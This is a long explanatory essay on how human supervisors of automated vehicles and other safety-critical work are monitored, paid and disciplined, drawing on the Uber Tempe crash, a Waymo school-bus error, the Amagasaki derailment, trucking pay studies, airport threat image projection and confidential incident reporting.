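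The safety driver spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the drive. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, enough to avoid the collision.

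Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which drivers logged the car's behaviour, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to the show, and had been looking at work messages on a company phone. Her own phone was outside the camera's view, so it is not possible to tell from the video alone what she was looking at. If her lawyers were right, work messages caused part of her distraction.

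About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But she missed the failure that came without a useful warning, like the students in Skitka's experiment who overlooked events that their automated aid did not flag.

### A rule that few people enforced

Under Uber's policy, the penalty for using a phone at the wheel was dismissal, so Vasquez risked her job by looking at one. She could also be rewarded for doing the job well, and had been for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber based that reward on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, not on mileage or ride-comfort targets. The company had also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so she had no passengers to please.

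Drivers who broke the phone rule were unlikely to lose their jobs. Uber had cameras facing its drivers, but managers seldom watched the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers breaking the rule. They dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

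Suppose a driver believes that managers check one shift in 1,000 and dismiss half of those they catch, and that losing the job would cost her $20,000. Her expected penalty for watching television is only $10 a shift. If managers checked one shift in 20, the expected penalty would be $500, even with the same rule and punishment.

Uber had also removed the person best placed to notice when a driver stopped watching the road. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for recording events and put one person in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two. Vasquez had started training as the second person and switched to training as a sole driver less than five months before the crash.

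The NTSB concluded that removing the second person from the car gave the driver more to do and took away a safeguard. It said the second person could spot hazards and, by being there, remind the driver of her responsibilities. That person could also have seen the phone and told a manager, so the change weakened accountability too. Vasquez would have had to look down in front of a colleague, though no one knows whether that would have stopped her.

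The danger to her own life did not keep the operator's eyes on the road either. She was unhurt in the collision, but when she looked down, she could not know whether the next hazard would be a pedestrian or a stopped truck that could kill her. On her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, long enough for a car to travel a third of a mile at the speed limit of 45 miles an hour. Her behaviour over the whole drive is therefore better evidence about the effect of physical danger than the collision itself.

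The Uber test driver may have thought the danger was small. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The company's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. If she knew this, she might reasonably have worried more about the traffic behind her than about the software.

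Investigators called the driver's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, gave the same explanation in a separate statement. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because gradually looking at the road less is different from starting a television show before setting off. The streaming began at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road. Someone making that choice in a garage can consider whether she will be caught, while someone whose mind wanders after half an hour may not be thinking about consequences at all. Better enforcement would therefore have had a fair chance of preventing the streaming, even if it did little about gradual inattention.

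When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that issued an alert in the car and sent a report to a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. The system made inattention far more likely to be detected without requiring a harsher penalty. Uber also limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour, so how much the camera helped cannot be determined from Uber's later safety record.

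### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency, and it attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona had not overseen testing sufficiently.

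The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones, and its finding of probable cause is not a legal verdict. US law forbids the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Prosecutors have to decide separately whether anyone committed a crime.

In March 2019, before prosecutors decided whether to charge the driver, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Her office had taken the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. She did not explain her reasoning in detail. The NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture eight months after her announcement. Polk also recommended that the police look further into what the driver could have seen.

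In August 2020, a grand jury in Maricopa County indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. Vasquez lost her job in that closure, and only she faced a criminal charge. This unequal outcome fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, in which a human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Her degree of control fits the idea less well, since an attentive driver could probably have stopped in time.

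The criminal penalty also shows that liability for outcomes can be a poor guide to everyday conduct. On the previous lap, Vasquez looked away for five times as long as she did just before the crash, and nothing happened to her.

### A correct stop and a wrong answer in Austin

NTSB investigators used video to reconstruct what happened around the Austin school bus on 12 January 2026 before the assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer. It was about 7:55 a.m. and clear daylight, and the road had two lanes in each direction. The Waymo car was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed in the opposite direction. The assistant then replied "No", and the Waymo car drove on, followed by the car behind it.

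Unlike in Tempe, where the software failed and the human did not correct it, the software in Austin had correctly stopped the car before a human's answer led it to drive on. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned had said that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cited the Austin case as a reason to doubt them. Waymo had written that its software can reject a suggestion when appropriate, which may well be true when the car can detect that a suggested path is blocked. But when the car requests help to determine whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for overruling the answer, because it would already need to know whether they were.

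Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence. That is a sensible question for Waymo, because half of its assistants work overseas and need only a local licence. At the other companies, all remote staff hold US licences except a few at Motional who cannot get one because of a physical disability. A missing licence is a less likely explanation here, because this assistant worked in Michigan. Knowing the rules of the road would not have been enough, since the assistant also had to see that the lights were flashing.

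The office also asked whether a slow connection had given the assistant outdated information. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those overseas. Such a delay matters when a car is moving through traffic, but here the car and the bus were both stopped and the bus's signals kept flashing. A frozen image would be a more plausible problem. A poor view of the lights, which go dark between flashes, would also be more plausible, although the bus had both stop arms out.

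The four cars that had already passed the bus may also have misled the assistant. Someone who sees traffic flowing past a bus might conclude that it is not loading children, especially if the picture is unclear. An assistant in a hurry would be more likely to rely on a cue like this, and Waymo scores its assistants on handling time, which gives them some reason to hurry.

The preliminary report does not show which of these explanations is right. Investigators have not published the assistant's pay, how long the assistant looked at the scene, how many other requests were waiting, or what Waymo did about the mistake. To find out whether hurry played a part, they could compare how long this answer took with the assistant's usual time and with colleagues' times for similar questions. They would learn little about the effect of distance from danger by comparing the answers of assistants in Michigan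 and the Philippines, since neither group is in the car.

The number of staff cannot explain the error by itself, either. Whether about 70 assistants on duty are enough for 3,000 cars depends on how often the cars request help, which Waymo has not disclosed. All seven companies refused to give this figure, and Markey's office found Tesla's refusal especially worrying because a mistake by Tesla's remote staff could move a vehicle directly.

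### What later investigations have added

The January error was one of many school-bus violations, and some of the others were caused by a software defect instead. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety agency, describes the defect. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded away its stop arm. From the road, this would look the same as the January error.

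Waymo had finished installing the update by mid-November, before it formally filed the recall and about two months before the assistant's wrong answer. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen school bus violations in Austin, including at least four since the update.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents under review happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Both statements could be true if most of the incidents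 after the update happened between November and March.

It would help to know how many of these incidents involved an assistant, because retraining assistants would not fix a defect that makes a car set off by itself. A software update could help with human error only if it reduced the need for an assistant's answer or added a check on it. For example, Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a stopped bus. The car, and occasionally the traffic behind it, would then wait longer.

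The company has faced most of the visible consequences so far. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, an article on the French-language motoring site Ecoloauto, reports that the Austin school district gave Waymo several $300 citations, but does not connect any of them to the January case. CBS News reported that the NTSB's investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would put its final report in early 2027. Until then, no one outside the investigation has good grounds for blaming the error on pay, distance or the assistant's character.

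### Fear of retraining at Amagasaki

On the morning of 25 April 2005, a West Japan Railway Company (JR West) commuter train derailed on a curve near Amagasaki, outside Osaka, and hit an apartment building. The Japan Times' *Driving a train under pressure* (2007) reports that 106 passengers and the 23-year-old driver, Ryujiro Takami, died. Another 555 people were injured.

Takami was in far more physical danger than a test driver approaching a pedestrian. According to Railway Gazette's summary of the investigators' interim report, the train entered a curve with a radius of 304 metres at 115 km/h, although the limit was 70 km/h. The sideways force on a train in a curve rises with the square of its speed, so it was about 2.7 times as great as at the limit. Takami did not apply the normal brake until the train was in the curve and, to the investigators' surprise, never used the emergency brake.

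A few minutes earlier, the driver had overrun the platform at Itami station by about 70 metres and had to back up, which made the train about 90 seconds late. He had good reason to worry, because ten months before, JR West had taken him off the trains for 13 days of retraining after he overran another station. This retraining, known as *nikkin kyoiku*, was as much punishment as instruction. Drivers had to write repeated reports about their mistakes, and some had to pull weeds or put up with verbal abuse from managers.

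After leaving Itami, Takami asked the conductor over the intercom to understate the overrun. The conductor then radioed the control centre and reported it as eight metres while the train was approaching the curve.

A news report republished by BLET, an American train drivers' union, says that Japan's accident investigation commission thought this radio conversation might have distracted Takami from braking. The commission also suggested that pressure to keep to an overly precise timetable may have contributed. Its final report, published in June 2007, concluded that he had probably been listening closely to the call and thinking about how to avoid more retraining. It added that JR West's treatment of drivers who made mistakes may have played a part.

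The commission had to infer Takami's state of mind because he had died. The evidence fits a distracted driver who braked too late better than one who took the curve too fast on purpose to make up time. Taking 300 metres of track at 115 km/h instead of 70 saves only about six seconds of a 90-second delay, and a driver who knew the line would have known how dangerous it was. The straight track before the curve had a limit of 120 km/h, so he reached the curve at a speed that had been permitted moments earlier.

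If the commission was right, the threat of punishment distracted Takami when he needed to think about the curve, rather than persuading him that the risk was worth taking. The threshold model does not capture this kind of harm. The threat also gave him a reason to hide his mistake. He had asked the conductor for a false figure, and the radio call that included it may have distracted him.

An automatic system that slowed trains before the curve would have prevented the derailment whatever the driver was thinking, but JR West had not yet installed one there. The criminal cases against the company's executives were based on this omission rather than on the retraining. Prosecutors charged Masao Yamazaki, a former president who had once been in charge of railway safety, with professional negligence, and a court acquitted him in 2012. Three other former presidents stood trial after a citizens'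 panel overruled the prosecutors' decision not to charge them, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld their acquittals in 2017.

Yamazaki had also tried to influence the investigation. According to The Japan Times' *Accident report leaked to JR West*, he repeatedly asked a member of the commission for its draft report. The member gave it to him and called for the deletion of a passage saying the accident could have been avoided. A later review found that the leak had not affected the final report.

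### What bodily danger did not prevent

| | Tempe | Austin | Amagasaki |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical danger** | On board, but unlikely to be hurt by hitting a pedestrian | None | On board, and killed |
| **Stakes at work** | Dismissal for phone use, seldom enforced; a performance reward | Scores for correctness and speed; loss of certification after a mistake | Humiliating retraining for overruns and delays |
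| **What the person did** | Looked down for five of the last six seconds | Answered "No" | Braked too late |
| **What investigators blamed** | Distraction, with poor oversight by Uber | Still under investigation | Late braking, probably due to distraction and fear of retraining |
| **Who was punished** | The driver received probation; prosecutors did not charge Uber | Waymo received citations for school-bus violations; no known penalty for the assistant | Courts acquitted four former presidents |

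Vasquez and Takami were both on board, and both failed to watch what was ahead. Their cases show that personal physical danger does not guarantee safe conduct, but it may still prevent some lapses. If it prevented nine out of ten, investigators would see only the tenth, and the only on-board operators they studied would be those whom the danger had not kept attentive.

The Austin case can't fill this gap. The assistant who made a mistake was not in danger, but people in danger make mistakes too. Five human drivers on the scene passed the same bus. Some may not have noticed the lights, and others may have knowingly broken the law.

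Uber and JR West seem to have made almost opposite errors. Uber had a severe penalty for inherently dangerous conduct but rarely checked for it. JR West reliably punished small mistakes, including ones that had hurt nobody, so harshly that a driver might think about the punishment while driving. Considered alone, the Tempe case might suggest stricter discipline, and the Amagasaki case more lenient discipline. It is reasonable to infer from the two cases together that a company could avoid both problems by checking often and responding mildly to most of what it finds. However, neither company had tried this before its accident, so the cases do not test it.

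### Hindsight and the interventions nobody investigates

Readers of an accident report already know the outcome, which makes the danger seem more obvious than it was at the time. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of unfamiliar historical events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who had been told the outcome gave higher estimates of its likelihood than people who had not.

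Landsberg described the Tempe crash as "predictable and avoidable". A driver who kept looking at a phone would predictably miss something eventually, but it was much harder to predict that this would happen on that road, where the previous ten years of crash records listed no pedestrian injuries or deaths. Anyone who reads about the Austin error likewise knows from the first line that the lights were flashing, while the assistant had to work that out from a screen, perhaps within seconds. Hindsight bias can make an investigator too confident about what a careful person would have done, though it does not excuse the driver or the assistant.

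Investigations of crashes are also subject to selection bias, which careful reasoning about a single crash can't remove. Suppose one test driver in ten uses a phone, and those drivers are ten times as likely to crash. Slightly more than half of all crashes would then involve a phone. An investigator who had seen only the crashes would correctly conclude that phones are dangerous, but might greatly overestimate how many drivers use them.

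Successful interventions are even less likely to attract attention. In one of the 37 incidents in Uber's records, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the driver took control, steered away and hit a parked car. This may have been an excellent decision, since a head-on collision would probably have been much worse. If the parked car hadn't been there, Uber would have logged another takeover instead of a crash, and the NTSB would have had no reason to mention it.

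Remote assistants' good work also tends to become public incidentally. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out from between two vehicles, causing minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that remote assistance staff in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb. The public knows about this response because federal investigators were examining the crash.

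The companies could provide the missing context by publishing how often their assistants intervene and how often they are wrong. If, for illustration, each of Waymo's 70 assistants on duty answered one request every two minutes, together they would give about 18 million answers a year. An error rate of one in 100,000 would still produce more than 180 wrong answers a year. One known mistake is therefore consistent with very good work, but also with bad work that school bus cameras happened not to record.

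Uber could have studied ordinary driving in Tempe, because its cameras recorded uneventful trips as well as the fatal one. A random sample of video from before and after the company removed the second person from the car could have shown whether drivers looked down more often when they were alone. The comparison would have needed to account for drivers' growing experience and for the new tablet, which also drew their eyes from the road. It would still have been better evidence of the effect of having a colleague in the car than the most detailed reconstruction of a single crash.

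## Workplace records on pay, planted tests and protected reporting

Uber recorded its test drivers for months but rarely watched the video. Employers in some older industries have kept comparable records for years, and researchers have analysed them. Trucking companies record their drivers' pay and crashes, factories count injuries, airports count how many fake weapons their screeners catch, and airlines and railways collect reports of mistakes. Few of these workers supervised automation, so each result may apply only partly to people who do.

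### Truck drivers' pay

Most long-distance truck drivers in the United States are paid by the mile. A driver who waits four hours at a loading dock usually earns little or nothing for that time, and can make up the loss only by driving longer or faster. These drivers' records cover actual wages and crashes, but not automation complacency, because the drivers steered their own trucks.

*Paying for Safety* (Belzer, Rodriguez and Sedo, 2002) analysed three sets of data for the US government. The most detailed set came from J.B. Hunt, a large trucking company that raised its mileage rates by an average of 39% in February 1997. The data contained monthly records on 11,540 drivers for the 13 months before the company announced the raise and the 13 months after the raise took effect. The researchers estimated each driver's monthly chance of crashing, allowing for age, time with the company, miles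 driven and season. Drivers whose starting rate was 10% higher were 34% less likely to crash, and a 10% raise during the study was associated with a 6% lower risk.

The raise was one of several changes. According to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), a review of this research, J.B. Hunt had mostly hired beginners and trained them on the job before the raise. It then used the higher rates to attract experienced drivers, screened applicants carefully, and said it would keep only the safest of its existing staff. It also promised to send drivers home within two weeks of a request. The average age of drivers in the records rose from 38.0 to 41.6.

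Crashes fell by about 50% after the raise, but a change of staff alone could have caused a drop that large. Suppose half of a company's drivers each crash once in 100 months and the other half each crash three times. If higher pay lets the company replace the second group with people like the first, crashes fall by half even though no driver has become more careful.

Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, tried to separate the two effects by studying drivers who worked for the company both before and after the raise. These drivers crashed less often afterwards, even allowing for the experience they had gained. Higher pay also made drivers less likely to leave, but this prevented crashes only by keeping older, more experienced people. This is the best evidence that a raise makes the same person drive more safely, but it is open to doubt because the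 company chose whom to keep and the study had no similar company without a raise for comparison.

Most of the other datasets also link higher pay to fewer crashes, but the size of the effect varies widely. Among 102 trucking companies, those that paid 10% more per mile had about 5% fewer crashes. Among drivers interviewed at truck stops, 10% higher pay went with a 21% lower chance of having crashed in the past year, although the statistical model as a whole was not significant. Land Line, the magazine of a drivers' association that favours higher pay, reports a later estimate by Belzer of 1% fewer crashes for every 1% more pay (*Higher truck driver pay linked to fewer crashes*). However, the National Academies also describe an analysis of 2018 data in which companies that paid above-average rates per mile had more crashes. Because the estimates differ so much, pay is probably a proxy for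 different things in different datasets, such as experience or good management.

A newer study of more than 40,000 companies, summarised in BGSU's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads*, found that the link between pay and safety weakens when jobs are scarce or companies face rising costs. This doesn't show whether higher pay attracts safer drivers or motivates drivers to be safer, because when jobs are scarce, even low-paying companies can hire good drivers, and badly paid drivers still fear dismissal.

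The National Academies concluded that the evidence for a causal effect of pay on fatigue and crashes is "not persuasive". They found no experiment that had randomly assigned commercial truck drivers to different forms of pay. Belzer and colleagues argued that the cause may not matter for public policy, since the roads become safer whether higher pay attracts careful drivers or makes drivers careful. That is true for a single company, but if it hires careful drivers away from its competitors, the total number of crashes may barely change. Higher pay across the industry would reduce crashes by changing who drives only if it brought safer people into trucking or kept them there.

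### Hours that nobody pays for

The way drivers are paid may matter as much as the amount. Belzer and colleagues calculated that the average trip in their comparison of companies was 906 miles and included about 3.6 hours of unpaid work, mostly waiting and loading. US rules limit a driver's working hours, so drivers have a reason to leave unpaid work out of the log and save those hours for driving. A flat fee for unloading gives them a reason to log just enough time to collect it. Only an hourly wage close to what they would earn by driving removes the reason to falsify the log.

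In a national survey, Kudo and Belzer (2023, *Safe rates and unpaid labour*) found that drivers paid for non-driving work worked fewer hours. Raising the mileage rate has a less certain effect on hours. Belzer and colleagues estimated that drivers worked more hours as their rate rose to about 31 cents a mile, and fewer as it rose further. The average driver in their survey earned 29.5 cents a mile, so a small raise might have led that driver to work more hours.

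Guo and Xiang (2024), in *Truck Driver Compensation and Crash Risk*, compared each driver who had been in a crash to up to five drivers who had not. Drivers paid partly by the mile and partly by the load had 2.3 to 3.5 times the odds of a crash compared with drivers paid by the hour, depending on the statistical model. But hourly drivers often have different jobs. The National Academies note that they are more likely to drive regular routes and sleep at home.

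Electronic logs have made it harder for truck drivers to hide driving time. After the US government required the logs, the share of roadside inspections that found a violation of the hours rules fell by about a third, from 1.17% to 0.77%, but speeding violations rose. Drivers were still paid by the mile, and many seem to have responded to stricter enforcement of the hours rules by driving faster.

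Remote supervisors mostly earn a wage for their time, which on this evidence is a good starting point. But something like mileage pay could return, for example in a contract that pays a remote driver only while the vehicle is moving.

### Bonuses for low accident counts

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. An independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The bonuses did not necessarily contribute to the explosion, but a low injury count clearly did not mean that the refinery was safe.

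GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, distinguishes two kinds of safety bonus. A rate-based bonus rewards workers for having few reported injuries, for example by paying $100 for a year without a reported injury. A behaviour-based bonus rewards particular acts, such as pointing out a hazard or suggesting an improvement. A worker can earn the rate-based bonus either by avoiding injuries or by not reporting them, and the employer cannot tell which from the number of reported injuries.

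Group bonuses add pressure from colleagues. If each member of a team of 20 gets $100 only when nobody reports an injury, a worker who reports a cut hand costs the others $1,900. Several experts GAO interviewed thought workers were most likely to stay silent when the injury was minor and the reward was large.

The research was much less clear than these opinions. GAO found six studies of safety bonuses published between 2001 and 2011. Three reported that bonuses reduced injuries, but none measured how many injuries went unreported. One of these, a 2002 study by Hinze, found fewer injuries with behaviour-based bonuses but no effect from rate-based ones. Only two of the six studies examined reporting directly. Both found that bonuses had no effect on it, but they relied on what workers said about their reporting. Researchers seldom have access to the medical records that would reveal injuries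 workers had hidden.

Later research suggests that punishment suppresses reports more than bonuses do. Lipscomb and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, surveyed about 1,000 apprentices anonymously. Reporting was about half as common where employers disciplined workers for being injured. Many apprentices feared reprisals, but the researchers found little sign that safety bonuses alone affected reporting. GAO describes a similar pattern at a large retail chain, where drug tests after accidents seemed to discourage staff from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide.

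An older scheme gave workers a reason not to hide injuries. From the 1970s, two American open-pit mines rewarded workers with trading stamps, exchangeable for goods, if they avoided injuries that led to lost working days or made safety suggestions that the company adopted. Workers lost stamps if they or their group had an accident, and also if they failed to report one. *The Long-Term Effects of a Token Economy on Safety Performance in Open-Pit Mining* (Fox, Hopkins and Anger, 1987) found that lost working days and accident costs fell substantially and stayed low for years. These outcomes are harder to conceal than a minor injury. But the scheme combined several rewards and penalties, so it is unclear which of them worked.

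Customers can also create the pressure. GAO surveyed American manufacturers and estimated that 38% of contractors whose customers had asked for their injury rates had bonuses tied to those rates, compared with 13% of those whose customers had not asked. This is a correlation, and larger firms may be more likely both to receive such requests and to have bonuses. Still, it shows how a figure requested by an outsider could end up affecting a worker's pay, as critics of the Norwegian ferry penalties fear.

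The factory workers and miners in these studies did not supervise automation. A remote supervisor could not hide a crash, because the vehicle would record it, but could hide a moment of sleep, a wrong answer that did no harm, or a feeling that the software had started to behave oddly. A company most needs these warnings, and a bonus for a year without incidents would give supervisors a reason not to report them.

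Rewarding safe acts is better in principle than rewarding safe outcomes, because a supervisor can control an act more easily. But if a company paid $20 for every hazard report, it would soon receive reports of trivial problems such as loose chair arms. Someone has to judge whether each act was useful, which is harder than counting acts.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have used planted tests for decades. Screeners look at X-ray images of one bag after another and almost never see a bomb. Threat image projection (TIP) software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into some of these images. In cabin baggage, the software usually merges a stored X-ray of the object with the image of a passenger's real bag. In hold baggage, where the passenger is not waiting beside the machine, it can show a complete image of a bag that does not exist.

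A screener who notices something suspicious presses a button. If the object was fake, the screener immediately sees a message identifying it as a test, and the passenger's bag continues. If the screener misses a fake object, a message appears about the miss. If the screener presses the button when the software has inserted nothing, staff treat the bag as a possible real threat and check it. The test takes a few seconds and rarely inconveniences a passenger.

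The scores are used mainly for training. Under EU rules, screeners must regularly practise recognising threats. Working with TIP can count as part of that training if the software has at least 6,000 images and the screener uses it for at least a third of their working hours. The employer must record the results and give them to the screener. Whether a score also affects pay or promotion depends on the employer.

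Detection rates are hard to find because governments do not want terrorists to know how often screeners miss a bomb, but some studies have published relative results. *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) analysed several months of TIP records from an airport and found that screeners' detection declined during a session at the screen when bags were arriving quickly. An airport could respond by shortening sessions at busy times, so planted tests are useful for finding faults in a roster as well as in individual screeners.

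A score needs many tests before it is a fair measure of one person. A screener who detects 70% of fake threats has a 15% chance of catching at least nine of the first ten. A colleague who detects 90% has a 26% chance of catching eight or fewer. A manager who paid bonuses after ten tests would often reward the wrong person, but after 50 tests such mistakes would be uncommon. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) likewise stressed in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that individual scores need a large amount of data to be reliable.

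It is less clear whether TIP makes screeners better at finding real bombs. Airports usually introduced it everywhere at once, leaving no obvious comparison group, and real bombs are too rare to measure how often screeners find them. Undercover tests with real objects are the nearest substitute. In 2015, ABC News reported that US government testers had smuggled banned items through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, more than ten years after the authorities had restored TIP there. The testers also had to pass body scanners and searches by hand, which TIP does not cover, so the results do not prove that TIP had failed. But they are a reason not to assume that good TIP scores mean a secure checkpoint.

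Screeners can also learn to recognise the fakes. The software may place a gun where no real bag would have room for it, or leave an edge that looks slightly too sharp. If the image library is small, staff start to remember the pictures. The US government switched TIP off after the attacks of September 2001 and, for this reason, used a much larger library when it brought TIP back in 2003. A screener who recognises fakes in these ways gets an excellent score that reveals little about how they would respond to a real bomb.

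An airport can check whether screeners have memorised its planted images by comparing detection rates for old and new ones. If screeners catch 90% of images that have been in the library for a year but only 70% of those added last week, they have probably memorised many of the old ones. The new images may also be harder to spot, so the airport should assign images to the old and new sets at random.

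Baggage screening resembles supervision more closely than trucking does, because screeners watch for something rare. Some X-ray machines mark suspicious areas automatically, and the screener has to decide whether to trust the machine. But screeners, like remote assistants, have time for a second look, so TIP provides much less evidence about test drivers.

### Reports without punishment

Planted tests can reveal only the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to test for. To learn about other mistakes, a company has to rely on reports from the people who make them.

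In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the system since 1976.

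A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding the report to a public database. NASA sends the part with the person's name back to them as a dated receipt. If the FAA later finds that the person broke a rule, it will not fine them or suspend their licence, as long as they sent the report within 10 days, the violation was not deliberate, and the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years.

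The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence, so a pilot who has been drinking gains nothing by reporting it. It also removes only the penalty, so the FAA can still investigate using other evidence and put the violation on the person's record. An airline may also have its own disciplinary rules. Still, a pilot who accidentally flies 500 feet too high has a strong reason to report it.

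NASA's reporting scheme covers people who supervise automation. Airline pilots spend much of each flight watching an autopilot, and many of their reports describe confusion about what it was doing. NASA has received more than two million reports and uses them to alert the FAA, airlines and manufacturers to hazards. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since the scheme began in 1976, but airlines also introduced collision warnings, better engines and realistic simulators in that time. No comparable country made those other changes without any reporting scheme, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the reports.

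We can't answer the question from the number of reports either. Suppose pilots make 10,000 mistakes of a certain kind in one year and report 1% of them, or 100. The next year they make only 5,000 but report 6%, or 300. Flying has become safer, but the number of reports has tripled. If pilots lose trust in the system and stop reporting, the number can also fall while flying becomes less safe. NASA warns that its reports show only the minimum number of times a problem has happened, not how common it is.

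In 2001, Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers and pilots who reported their mistakes. Controllers' reports of aircraft coming too close together roughly tripled within a year. The increase is much more likely to have come from more honest reporting than from controllers becoming three times as careless.

American railways have a similar scheme, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which began with a trial at a Union Pacific site in Nebraska in 2007. NASA now receives these reports too. A team from the railway, the unions and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) then looks for the cause and recommends changes. Workers who report are generally protected from discipline by their employer and penalties from the regulator, unless the event involved a deliberate violation, drug or alcohol use, or a serious accident.

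Evidence of an effect on safety is somewhat better for the railways. The FRA reported that one of the first sites moved roughly a third more rail cars between incidents after the scheme began. A derailed car is hard to hide, so this measure depends much less on workers' willingness to speak than a count of reports does. But only one site is involved, and it may have improved for other reasons. The FRA also reported that disciplinary cases fell steeply there, but some of that fall was to be expected because the scheme was meant to replace discipline.

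Large freight railways hesitated to join the protected reporting program, partly because a worker could escape discipline by repeatedly reporting the same mistake. The concern is reasonable, but the railway learns about the mistake from those reports and can fix it. Without protection, the worker may keep making the mistake and not report it.

### A control room built on these records

A company could combine these arrangements in a control room. Suppose 30 supervisors watch driverless shuttles on screens and can stop any shuttle immediately. They stop shuttles 600 times in a month. Over the same month, the software also saves 60,000 short clips in which a supervisor was watching and let the shuttle continue. In 60 of these clips, the supervisor missed a hazard, but the company does not know which ones.

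The company would not lower supervisors' pay or performance scores, or count it against them for promotion, if they made a stop that was reasonable on the information they had. The evidence for this rule comes mainly from the threshold model, in which a penalty for every intervention makes a supervisor wait for stronger signs of danger. Aviation's protection for honest mistakes shows that an industry can operate a similar rule for decades, but nobody seems to have tested this rule on supervisors of driverless vehicles.

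A supervisor could abuse the rule by stopping shuttles to rest and calling it caution. Managers could abuse it by judging a stop unreasonable only after learning that the road had been clear. The company can limit both by having reviewers watch what the supervisor saw, only up to the moment of the decision. Before learning whether the supervisor stopped the shuttle or what happened next, the reviewers would write down whether a careful person would have stopped it. This also reduces hindsight bias.

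Reviewers should also see clips without interventions, mixed in with the others. Otherwise a supervisor who never stops a shuttle would never face a review. Uber left most of its video in Tempe unwatched, which shows the risk of not checking such supervisors. But choosing clips purely at random would waste most of the reviewers' time. If they watched 600 random clips out of 60,000, they would find a missed hazard less than once a month on average.

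The company could do better by using software to flag clips with hard braking, a close pass or an unusual object. If the software flagged 1,200 clips containing 48 of the 60 missed hazards, a random sample of 400 flagged clips would contain about 16 of them. The reviewers should also watch 200 random unflagged clips to learn, over many months, what kinds of hazard the software fails to flag. Adding 200 of the interventions would bring the total to 800 clips a month. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 40 hours, or about a quarter of one full-time job.

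Supervisors could respond by taking care only in situations they expect the software to flag, which is another reason to keep the unflagged sample. Reviewers might also judge their friends too leniently. Having a second person judge some clips independently would reveal large differences between reviewers. A supervisors' representative could help settle disputes, as union members do on the railways' review teams.

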